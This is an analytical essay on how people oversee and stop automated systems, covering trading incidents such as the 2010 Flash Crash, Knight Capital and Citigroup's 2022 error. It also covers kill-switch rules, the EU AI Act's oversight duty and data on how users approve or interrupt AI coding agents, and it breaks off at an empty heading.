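On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The staffs of the US futures and share regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the report's timeline and analyse trading records from the futures market where the crash began.

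Prices had been falling all day, partly because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:40 p.m. the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was down 4.35%, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company had begun to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value rises or falls by $50 for each point the S&P 500 moves. Selling E-minis makes money when the index falls, so the company was selling them as a hedge, to offset possible losses on its shares. The regulators did not name the company, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed.

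People at the company chose what to sell and how much, and an execution algorithm handled the selling. It was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. A rule like this should stop a large seller from swamping a quiet market, but volume also rises when traders are rushing to get out. The five-minute volumes in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), an account by CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, average about 14,800 contracts a minute from 2:30 to 2:35 and about 49,500 from 2:40 to 2:45. At 9% of volume, the algorithm's selling target more than tripled, from roughly 1,300 contracts a minute to 4,500, while the price was dropping.

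At first there were enough buyers. Some were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At 4,500 contracts a minute, the algorithm alone could have used up those orders in 14 seconds if no new ones had arrived.

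At that moment the exchange's software stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The software checks for chains of stop orders, in which one sale pushes the price down far enough to trigger the next. If the waiting stop orders would carry the price beyond a set range, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. The software overrode both human traders and other automated systems. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% since 2:32. It steadied when trading resumed, and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

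The exchange's other limits had not helped. It capped a single order at 2,000 contracts, but that did not stop a program from selling 75,000 in small pieces. Its longer trading halts applied only after a fall of at least 10%.

The pause also applied only to futures. Many shares kept falling, and after the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, orders went to other markets with fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many came from small investors whose stop orders had turned into sales at whatever price was available. These investors had decided in advance to sell and had no chance to reconsider. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than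 60% away from the market price, so people overrode the machines afterwards in these cases, but a sale at 55% below the market price still stood.

The fund company's staff had about 13 minutes to stop the algorithm before the pause. They could presumably see the price falling, but this didn't indicate a fault, because the algorithm was following its instructions, which didn't take price into account.

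The main dispute is over how much the high-frequency traders were to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that they made the crash worse but did not cause it. These firms often take the last few contracts available at the best price, just before the price moves, and then offer to trade at the next price. This hardly matters on a calm day, but on 6 May it used up the remaining buy orders faster. It also raises costs for market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell all day, so they may keep smaller positions and have less capacity to absorb a large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure that last effect, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after they published their first results.

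CME Group saw no sign that trading algorithms had caused the fall. It pointed out that the most active traders had bought about as much as they sold, and suspected that the cause was the different rules of the stock markets. Those differences could explain why a share traded for a cent. They don't explain the fall in futures well, because the E-mini had already reached its low when New York slowed trading in the three shares CME Group discusses. Balanced buying and selling doesn't rule out high-frequency traders as a cause either, because a firm that buys 1,000 contracts and quickly sells them again has absorbed none of a 35,000-contract sale. CME Group was also defending its own market, four days after the event, and called its conclusions provisional.

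The regulators' account and the academic one agree more closely, but they aren't independent, since the regulators drew partly on an early version of the same analysis. The strongest evidence is for the sequence of events, in which a very large sale, made without regard to price, met a market that was running out of buyers. It is less certain that the five-second pause caused the recovery. The price began to rise within seconds of the pause, which suggests that it did, but by then E-minis were also cheap enough to attract buyers.

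### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Unlike the fund company's algorithm, which followed its users' instructions, the software at Knight Capital did something nobody had asked for. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of the incident is the SEC order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

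Knight's router, SMARS, received customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the markets. People decided what to buy or sell, and the router automated everything after that. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, a working counter would stop it after ten purchases, but without the counter it would keep buying.

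This did no harm while Power Peg stayed off. But in July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician had to copy the new code to eight servers and missed one. Knight did not require anyone to check the work. The setting now started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

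The first signs came before the market opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent 97 emails to a group of staff that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Even someone who did might have found the wording reassuring, since Knight had meant to disable Power Peg years earlier. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost Knight any money.

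At 9:30 the market opened, and 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. The router sent millions of orders in response. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of 74 others it had sold without owning.

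Senior staff noticed the problem at the opening, when their monitoring screen showed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer. The account had a $2 million limit, which the unwanted positions would have passed in less than a second at that morning's average pace. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The screen did not display the limit, so staff had to know the figure to see that the account had exceeded it. The screen also gave no alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't show where the trades were coming from, because the account collected them from several sources.

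In Li's terms, the staff had to take over observing and diagnosing while the router kept trading. Knight had just installed new code, so they mistakenly removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This restored the old Power Peg on those servers too, and further customer orders triggered it. Undoing the latest change is a sensible response to many software faults, but here it spread the fault. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of this step, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss resulted.

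Knight's staff had no written procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. That may have mattered more than the wrong diagnosis. The staff didn't need to understand the fault to know that the firm was acquiring billions of dollars of shares by mistake, and disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. Knight lost more than $460 million.

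Several simple precautions could have prevented this or made it much smaller. A second technician could have noticed the missed server. Software could have compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in, much like a check on the number of shares that Li's trend-following algorithm should have bought. Knight had a system that automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies in response to losses, but it had nothing similar for the router. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send out orders by mistake.

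### Citigroup in London, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, a person made the original mistake, and several automated systems could have stopped it. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank's London trading company a total of about £62 million. They published detailed accounts in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

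On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader entered the basket directly into the order system. The system had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

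The trader did check the size. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but its data feed was down and the system used −1 as the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which was just the number the trader had typed with a minus sign. The trader was expecting a sale of 58 million, so they went ahead. They didn't look at other fields on the same screen, which showed the true value.

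At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks, all in one list. One soft block should have warned that the whole basket exceeded $100 million. Because data was missing, its message read only that the system couldn't find the value, and it was at the bottom of the list. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading to the end. A last box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

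The remaining orders went to an execution algorithm, which was set to sell them by the end of the day. The table shows how the money moved through the bank's systems.

| Step | Orders | Value | Who overrode whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion | |
| Hard blocks cancel some orders | 58 | $248 billion | The machine overrides the trader |
| Trader dismisses the soft warnings | 291 go on | $196 billion | The trader overrides the machine |
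| Execution system rejects some orders | 7 | $7 billion | The machine overrides the trader |
| Execution system suspends others during the sale | 242 | $163 billion | The machine overrides the trader |
| Trader cancels what is left | 42 still active | $24.6 billion | The trader overrides the algorithm |

Machines therefore stopped about 94% of the basket by value. In just under 14 minutes, the algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

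The hard blocks let so much through because they tested each order separately. The limit was $2 billion per order, which was above the average order in the mistaken basket (about $1.3 billion) and some 12,000 times the average order in the intended one (about $166,000). Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the value of a whole basket, set at $4 billion in 2022, which would have cancelled everything, but nobody had installed it in London. Cancelling part of a basket also leaves the wrong mixture of shares, the same problem a rejected order causes in Li's model of basket trading.

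Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved beyond a set limit. The bank had raised that limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had never reviewed the change. The control suspended only eight of the 242 orders.

The people responsible for oversight did no better. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but passed none of them on. When the market dropped, that desk called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause, which was visible in its own monitoring system. A second team, whose software had filtered out nearly all the alerts, sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

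The trader discovered the error after opening a risk screen at 9:07 to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The screen should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain from rising prices. Instead it showed a growing position of $800 million that would gain from falling prices. The trader went back to the order system, saw what had happened, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. This looks much like the near misses that Leaver and colleagues studied, except that the error had already reached the market.

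The trader did ignore a warning that was plain enough, but a list of 711 messages, most of them hidden and many about the same thing, is a poor way to tell someone that a basket is thousands of times too large. A single message that gave the total and required the trader to retype it would have been harder to dismiss. The last box did give the total, but by then the trader had already checked the size once and seen the expected number.

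It helped that the algorithm sold slowly. It followed a schedule based on the usual volume at each time of day, so unlike the rule in the Flash Crash, it didn't speed up when others began to trade more. When the trader cancelled, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received.

### Auto-deleveraging in October 2025

Blocks can also cause losses when they stop half of a balanced trade. The PRA describes an earlier case, from May 2018, in which Citigroup was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders for being too large. Staff saw that the purchase had failed and resent part of it with no price limit, but did not see in time that the sale had failed too. The purchase drove up the closing price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next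 morning.

Some cryptocurrency exchanges have software that does something similar on purpose. It's called auto-deleveraging, and it closes a profitable trader's position without asking.

The practice is common in markets for perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and have no end date. The buyer gains if the price rises, the seller gains if it falls, and the loser's deposit pays the winner. Suppose a buyer deposits $10,000 to back a contract on 1,000 coins at $100 each. If the price falls to $90, the buyer's deposit is gone. The exchange tries to close the buyer's position before that happens, which is called liquidation. But if the price drops to $80 before the exchange can find anyone to take over the position, the seller has made $20,000, but the buyer's deposit covers only $10,000 of it.

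Exchanges usually keep an insurance fund to pay the difference. If the fund is too small, the exchange can close the two traders' positions against each other at $90. The seller then gets $10,000, which the buyer's deposit can cover, and loses the other $10,000 of paper profit. Exchanges generally start with the traders who have the largest profits relative to their deposits, though the exact rule varies.

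An exchange can't rely on volunteers for this, because every winning trader would rather it closed someone else's position. Without auto-deleveraging, the exchange would have to cover the shortfall itself, spread the loss over everyone who had made money, or fail and perhaps pay nobody in full. All four stages are automatic, and the trader learns of the closure afterwards, which matches level 7 of the ten-level scale. Traders accept this possibility when they join the exchange, but they can't veto a closure.

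On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations within a day, though this figure is less reliable than those for the other incidents because it comes from data the exchanges chose to publish. Most of the positions were losing money, but exchanges including Binance and Hyperliquid also automatically reduced or closed profitable ones, a process called auto-deleveraging.

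The most serious complaint came from traders who were using these contracts as a hedge, because they could lose money when other traders had taken risks. Suppose the seller in the example also owns 1,000 coins. At $80, the coins have lost $20,000 and the contract has gained $20,000, so the seller has lost nothing. If the exchange closes the contract at $90, the contract gains only $10,000 and the seller has lost $10,000 overall. The seller also still owns the coins, now without protection, and loses another $10,000 if the price falls to $70.

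Traders also objected that they couldn't tell how close they were to the front of the queue, or check that an exchange had closed no more positions than it needed to. An exchange could address these complaints by publishing its rule and its calculations. The first complaint is harder to address, because to spare hedged traders an exchange would have to know what they owned elsewhere, which it often can't know.

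Auto-deleveraging can leave its targets better off. If the price in the example had rebounded to $95, a seller whose contract the exchange closed at $90 would have done better than one who kept it. But that gain would have been luck, because the exchange would have timed the closure to protect itself.

### What the machines stopped and what they spread

| Incident | Stages automated | Who could stop it | Time available | What they saw |
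|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Action | The seller's staff; the exchange's software | About 13 minutes before the pause | Probably a falling price |
| Knight Capital | All stages of routing | Knight's staff | About 45 minutes, after 89 minutes of emails | A growing position, with no limit or source shown |
| Citigroup | Action | The trader; monitoring staff; the bank's software | Just under 14 minutes | 711 warnings, then a position in the wrong direction |
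| Auto-deleveraging | All four | Nobody outside the exchange | None | A notice afterwards |

The first three systems built up positions at similar rates, about $140 million a minute for the seller in the Flash Crash, $150 million for Knight and $100 million for Citigroup. Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight, probably in part because its trader stopped the algorithm in under a third of the time. The bank's blocks had also suspended most of the orders by then.

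Whether a block helped depended largely on what it measured and what it was connected to. The exchange's pause in 2010 responded to the price, which the seller's instructions had left out. Citigroup's hard blocks checked single orders, but the mistake was in the total. Knight had a suitable limit of $2 million, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Auto-deleveraging worked as its designers intended, but it protected the exchange by moving part of the loss to traders who had made no mistake.

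## How trading firms and regulators keep people able to intervene

Knight's staff had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market, but Tyler Capital, a London trading firm of about 50 people, did. In February 2017 Tyler withdrew from a market while its algorithms were working normally, because its staff could no longer watch them closely enough. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) reconstructs the incident from interviews, visits to the firm and its internal documents.

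### Supervising a model that nobody can read

Tyler Capital has traded only with machine learning since 2014. Its system works out strategies from market data and trades futures at high speed, mainly on CME Group's Chicago exchange. Unlike Li's trend-following algorithm, a deep neural network has no written rule behind its orders, which come from a very large number of numerical weights learned from data.

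*Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) examines how a trading firm tries to explain the predictions of such a network. The people doing this partly treat the machine as if it were human and partly think in the machine's terms. Borch and Min compare the relationship to companionship between species. For instance, a dog's owner can learn to anticipate what the dog will do without knowing how its brain works.

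This familiarity may help staff notice when a system behaves oddly. But it is based on the system's past behaviour, so it is least useful in a market unlike any the system has traded in before. In an article based on 213 interviews, Borch also finds that some machine-learning systems change what firms don't know about their own trading, particularly when market conditions shift dramatically.

People then have to exercise judgement earlier. Drawing on more than a decade of fieldwork, Borch explains in *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) that experts used to devise strategies for people or programs to carry out, while firms now build models that generate the strategies themselves. Staff at Tyler Capital no longer choose trades, but they guard against bad data that could mistrain the system, take measures to stop it from manipulating the market, and decide when to cut it off.

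They made that last decision in February 2017, after a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that carried Tyler Capital's high-speed monitoring. The network provider had laid the cables far apart so that one accident wouldn't break both. The firm's trading computer was next to the exchange's in Illinois and kept trading.

Staff in London received an automatic alert that they could no longer see the firm's orders. The head of trading took charge, called in engineers and outside partners, and tried a manual monitoring tool that the exchange provided. He decided the tool wasn't good enough because it was slightly slower than the lost connection, so he used the kill switch, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders. The network came back about 12 hours later, and staff then checked the whole system and reconciled every order.

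Trading firms routinely use a kill switch when they are losing too much money. Tyler Capital used it before anything had gone wrong with its trading, and nobody had to understand the neural network to make that decision. However, the process took almost 30 minutes, while the algorithms could act in microseconds. Min and Borch think most firms would have reacted much faster to a critical failure.

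In 2018 the firm hired an American law firm to run a simulated disaster. In the scenario, several failures combined to make the system build up huge positions and start a market panic while its monitoring was broken. Staff had to loosen some of the system's controls to make the failure severe enough. The lawyers then questioned staff as a regulator would. They judged the system's protections extremely strong, but the firm still tightened some of its monitoring procedures.

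Tyler Capital hoped to set a standard for its industry and let Min and Borch name it, so it had an interest in looking careful. Their wider set of 189 interviews suggests that it had gone further than most firms, so its practices are better evidence of what a firm can do than of what firms usually do.

### What the New York Stock Exchange kept of its floor

Tyler Capital's staff intervened by withdrawing from the market. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) tried to keep people who could take over the trading. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) traces the exchange's automation through visits and interviews between 2003 and 2013.

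In 2003, specialists ran much of the trading. The exchange assigned each stock to one specialist, who gathered orders from brokers on the floor, held an auction and set the price. Specialists also had to buy and sell with their own money to limit sudden price movements. Before committing to a large order, a broker could ask the specialist how much interest there was.

A 2005 federal regulation required exchanges to respond to orders almost immediately, but a manual auction could take 30 seconds. The NYSE first responded with Hybrid, a system that ran algorithms and manual auctions at the same time. It failed because the algorithms kept filling orders while the specialist was still trying to collect them.

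The second design, introduced in November 2008, used automatic and manual trading at different times. During ordinary trading, the specialists, now called designated market makers, used their own algorithms. People still ran the auctions at the opening and close of the market. If a stock's price moved past a set threshold between those auctions, the exchange switched that stock from automatic to manual trading.

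Beunza and Millo call this "blended automation". It depends on duplication (the exchange pays for both a data centre and a trading floor) and exceptionality (people take over only at fixed times and in unusual conditions). The daily auctions also gave staff the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. But under this design, brokers no longer gathered around the specialist during the day, so they passed on less of what they knew.

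The Flash Crash of May 2010 tested the design. Afterwards, Nasdaq cancelled 12,306 trades made at absurd prices and Arca, the NYSE's fully electronic exchange, cancelled 4,903, while the NYSE trading floor cancelled none. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell to $39 elsewhere but only to $56 on the floor. A trader who was there told Beunza and Millo that market makers had to remember that prices on other exchanges were "not real".

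Beunza and Millo conclude that people made the exchange more resilient because they could recognise that no economic news justified the fall, and because market makers had a duty to keep trading. The comparison with Arca supports their conclusion because the two exchanges had the same owner. The NYSE's lawyer also reported that the exchange's share of trading rose from 21% on earlier days to 26% during the crash, so the floor had not avoided bad trades simply by doing less business.

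It is harder to tell from one crash how much human judgement helped. The switch to manual trading also slowed the market, which may itself have helped, since the five-second pause in E-mini futures that day seems to have worked without any human judgement. The duty to keep trading may have mattered too, and an exchange could impose that duty on firms that use only algorithms.

The count of cancelled trades also leaves out effects on other exchanges. When the NYSE slowed trading, orders went elsewhere, and some of them may have pushed prices down further there. The slowdown could therefore have protected NYSE prices partly by moving selling to other exchanges.

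### The case for full automation

A crash shows little about how a market works on the other 250 or so trading days of the year. Beunza and Millo cite a 2011 study in which Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found that automation narrowed the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell. Investors pay part of that gap every time they trade.

Suppose, with invented figures, that full automation saves investors one cent a share on a billion shares a day. That comes to $10 million a day, or $2.5 billion a year. If it also causes a crash every five years that costs investors $1 billion, the crashes cost them an average of $200 million a year, less than a tenth of the saving.

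Human intermediaries can also abuse their position, whereas an algorithm that matches orders strictly by price and time can't favour an order because of who placed it. Regulators accused NYSE specialists of trading ahead of their customers and of placing themselves unnecessarily between buyers and sellers. The specialist firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle with the exchange, although a judge later reversed the convictions of leading specialists.

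Many customers preferred the electronic markets, and the NYSE's share of trading in US stocks fell from about 78% in 2003 to 27% in 2009. The trading floor's slowness was a major disadvantage, though some of the fall was due to other attractions of the electronic markets, such as rebates and the low prices of exchanges that banks partly owned.

These arguments are weaker against the exchange of 2010 than against that of 2003, when they were strong, because by 2010 the exchange used algorithms for nearly the whole day and so could offer much of the same saving. The 2010 exchange's main weakness was its long-term prospects. Beunza and Millo doubted that short daily auctions would be enough to train a new generation, and expected market makers to invest more in their algorithms as the algorithms earned more of their income.

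### Limits and kill switches in law

An exchange can decide how its market switches to manual trading, but it doesn't control the software inside each firm. Regulators have placed duties on the firms themselves. In the United States, the most important of these duties come from the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010.

The rule covers brokers and dealers with direct access to a securities market, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Their systems must check each order before it reaches the market. One check rejects any order that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit. If a customer has used $9 million of a $10 million limit, the system must reject an order for another $2 million. Another check rejects likely mistakes, such as duplicate orders or orders with an extreme price or size.

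The broker has to keep control of these checks so that customers can't switch them off. The checks apply whether a person or an algorithm produced the order, but they don't cover futures such as the E-mini, which a different regulator oversees. Someone at the firm still has to connect the limits required by law to the orders. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it.

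MiFID II, a set of European Union financial market rules, has applied since 2018. A more detailed regulation, RTS 6, sets out what investment firms must do if they use trading algorithms. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains the required checks in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance.

| Control | What it stops |
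|---|---|
| Price collar | An order priced too far from the market |
| Maximum value and maximum volume | An order that is too large |
| Message limit | A flood of orders, changes and cancellations |
| Execution throttle | A strategy that has run a set number of times |

The throttle gives people the most direct role. Once a strategy has run the permitted number of times, the system disables it until a designated staff member turns it back on. This works like consent on the ten-level scale, except that the person approves a whole run of trades instead of each order.

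RTS 6 also requires a kill switch. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys says the British version, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires firms to be able to withdraw unexecuted orders immediately. Like the panic button in Li's model, the switch can't undo trades that have already gone through.

These duties apply even when a trader approves every order. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a program determines the timing, price, quantity or any other feature of an order beyond where to send it. The duties don't apply to a program that only tells a trader about an opportunity, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade.

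The briefing also says traders should not be able to override a hard block themselves, even with someone else's consent, or get round it by splitting a rejected order into smaller pieces. Changing the limit requires a review involving the firm's risk and compliance staff. ESMA expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's permission.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

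The EU's AI Act contains a broader duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

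This goes further than a kill switch, because someone can press a switch without understanding the system it stops. RTS 6 requires less of compliance staff, who need only a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work.

Article 14 doesn't currently apply to trading algorithms. It covers high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, judges whether people should get credit, or prices life and health insurance. ESMA states that algorithmic trading is not on the list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed every year. A bank could therefore have to comply with Article 14 for the model that assesses its borrowers but not for the model that trades its shares. Members of the public who deal directly with a trading system may have to be told that it is AI, but that is a separate and much lighter requirement.

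Article 14 does not yet apply even to the systems it covers. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation extended the deadlines for high-risk systems and came into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was meant partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that will help them comply.

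### Where firms' controls fall short

The trading rules already apply, and the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms follow them. The firms varied in size and traded with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. At many of them, an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm's server.

The weaknesses mostly involved gaps in staff knowledge and unclear responsibility. Some firms had not clearly defined who owned these controls, and some had lists of algorithms that didn't name the people approved to operate them. Some compliance staff poorly understood how the controls worked. If an algorithm starts behaving strangely, uncertainty about who may stop it could use up the few minutes in which stopping it would help.

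Some firms also tested their algorithms under only a narrow range of simulated market conditions, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' tests. These firms may not know how their algorithms behave in a crisis until one happens.

The FCA based its findings on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, requests for data and meetings. These are good ways to find a missing policy, but they can't show how quickly staff would react to a real fault. The regulator gave every firm individual feedback. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it required formal attestations from two firms and, by September 2025, had made no further data requests.

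European supervisors examined trading firms' controls in 2024 because of the crash that followed Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022. ESMA reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but practices often differed between firms and were not always robust.

Machine learning also makes these controls harder to apply. Firms must test an algorithm again after any material change, but a learning system may change a little each time it recalibrates. ESMA warns that many small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. For example, a model that buys 1% more after each of 70 updates ends up buying about twice as much as the version the firm approved. The firm would detect this by comparing the current model with the last approved version rather than with yesterday's.

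### Whether a person can intervene at machine speed

Nobody can veto an order that a program sends within microseconds. But a fault often lasts much longer than a single order, so stopping it late may still be worthwhile. The table shows how large a position a faulty system would build up after different delays at Knight's average pace of about $150 million a minute.

| What stops the trading | Delay | Position by then |
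|---|---|---|
| A $2 million limit connected to the orders | Under a second | $2 million |
| A person who reacts within a minute | 1 minute | $150 million |
| A person as slow as Citigroup's trader | 14 minutes | $2.1 billion |
| Staff as slow as Tyler Capital's | 30 minutes | $4.5 billion |

An automatic limit has to contain the damage, because even a perfect response to an alarm would come too late. RTS 6 allows a monitoring system up to five seconds to raise an alert, and by then the position would already be $12.5 million. People have to choose the limit beforehand, when they have time to think.

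People remain useful for catching faults that the limits miss. For example, the random order sizes in Li's algorithm could hide modest overbuying. People also have to decide when it is safe to start again, which they rarely have to do in milliseconds.

Like Knight, Tyler Capital could have stopped its system before diagnosing the problem, but it spent most of the half hour assessing the problem and its options while the algorithms kept trading. A firm could make the shutdown come first by having its trading computer turn itself off unless it receives a signal every minute that staff can see its orders. Staff could then investigate while risking only missed profit.

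Such caution may harm the rest of the market. If several firms relied on the same cables, they would all withdraw at once. Something similar happened in the Flash Crash, when the NYSE's public price data for some stocks fell more than 20 seconds behind on average. Trading firms compare this data with the faster feeds they buy directly from exchanges. When the two differed, many firms' systems automatically stopped trading, which left fewer buyers in a falling market. Official investigators did not consider these pauses a dominant cause of the crash, but later researchers considered them more important.

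Min and Borch therefore argue that careful firms are not enough to make a market stable. They suggest strengthening market makers' duty to keep trading in bad conditions. In 2021, the London Stock Exchange required its derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam excused its market makers altogether during extreme volatility. A stricter rule would keep more buyers in the market during a crash, but it would still have to let a firm switch off an algorithm that its staff can no longer monitor.

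## How much of an AI agent's work people still check

A trading algorithm only sends orders, so a firm can cap the size of an order or a position in advance. An AI agent, a model with tools that let it act, may do many different things in one task. An agent told to fix a fault in a payroll program might read files, rewrite code, run commands and search the web. No single numerical limit can cover all of these actions, so whoever uses the agent has to decide which of them a person will check, and when.

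### Settings for an agent

The strictest common setting makes the agent ask for approval before every command or file change. A looser one makes it ask only before risky steps, such as deleting data. The agent may also finish the whole job before a person reviews the result, or nobody may review it at all.

| Setting | The person's part in each step | The person's part in the result |
|---|---|---|
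| Approval of each step | Consent | Optional review |
| Approval of risky steps | Consent to risky steps, information about the rest | Optional review |
| Review of finished work | Information | Consent |
| No review | Information, if anyone opens the log | Information, if anyone looks |

Asking for consent is level 5 on the ten-level scale, and informing the person corresponds to levels 7 to 9. None of these settings offers the level 6 veto, where the system waits a set time for an objection before acting. A user who is watching can interrupt the agent, but as with the panic button in Li's model, this doesn't undo earlier steps. The user can often restore a file, but can't recall a sent email.

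In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade agents by the user's role. At the first level the user is an operator, who directs everything the agent does. At the second the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work and can take over at any point. At the third the user is a consultant, who gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads. At the fourth the user is an approver, and the agent contacts the user only when it fails, reaches a risky step, or needs permission under conditions the user may have set beforehand. At the fifth the user is an observer, who has a log to read and an emergency off switch.

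The last two roles match two of the settings, approval of risky steps and no review. Approval of every step is harder to place, because the settings describe who gives permission and the roles mainly describe who leads. With this setting, the agent leads the work, as it does at the higher levels, but can't run a command without the user's permission. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches each level of its own five-level scale to a range on the ten-level scale, which is probably as exact as such a comparison can be.

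Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers choose, so a very capable agent could still have a low level of autonomy. They also leave open the question of how to keep approvers from drifting into meaningless approvals.

### What users do as they gain experience

The most detailed measurements are of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times.

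Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may be right, but other explanations fit too. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it when the agent asks, so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks. People who didn't trust the agent may have given up long before their 750th session. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching mistakes. Users supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of all interruptions, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they stopped the agent to inform or correct it in about 3% of turns.

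The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. These questions are useful, but a user who relies on them lets the machine decide when it needs supervision, much as at level 9.

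People were also less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that, for agents its customers had built on its models, a person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### What the logs leave out

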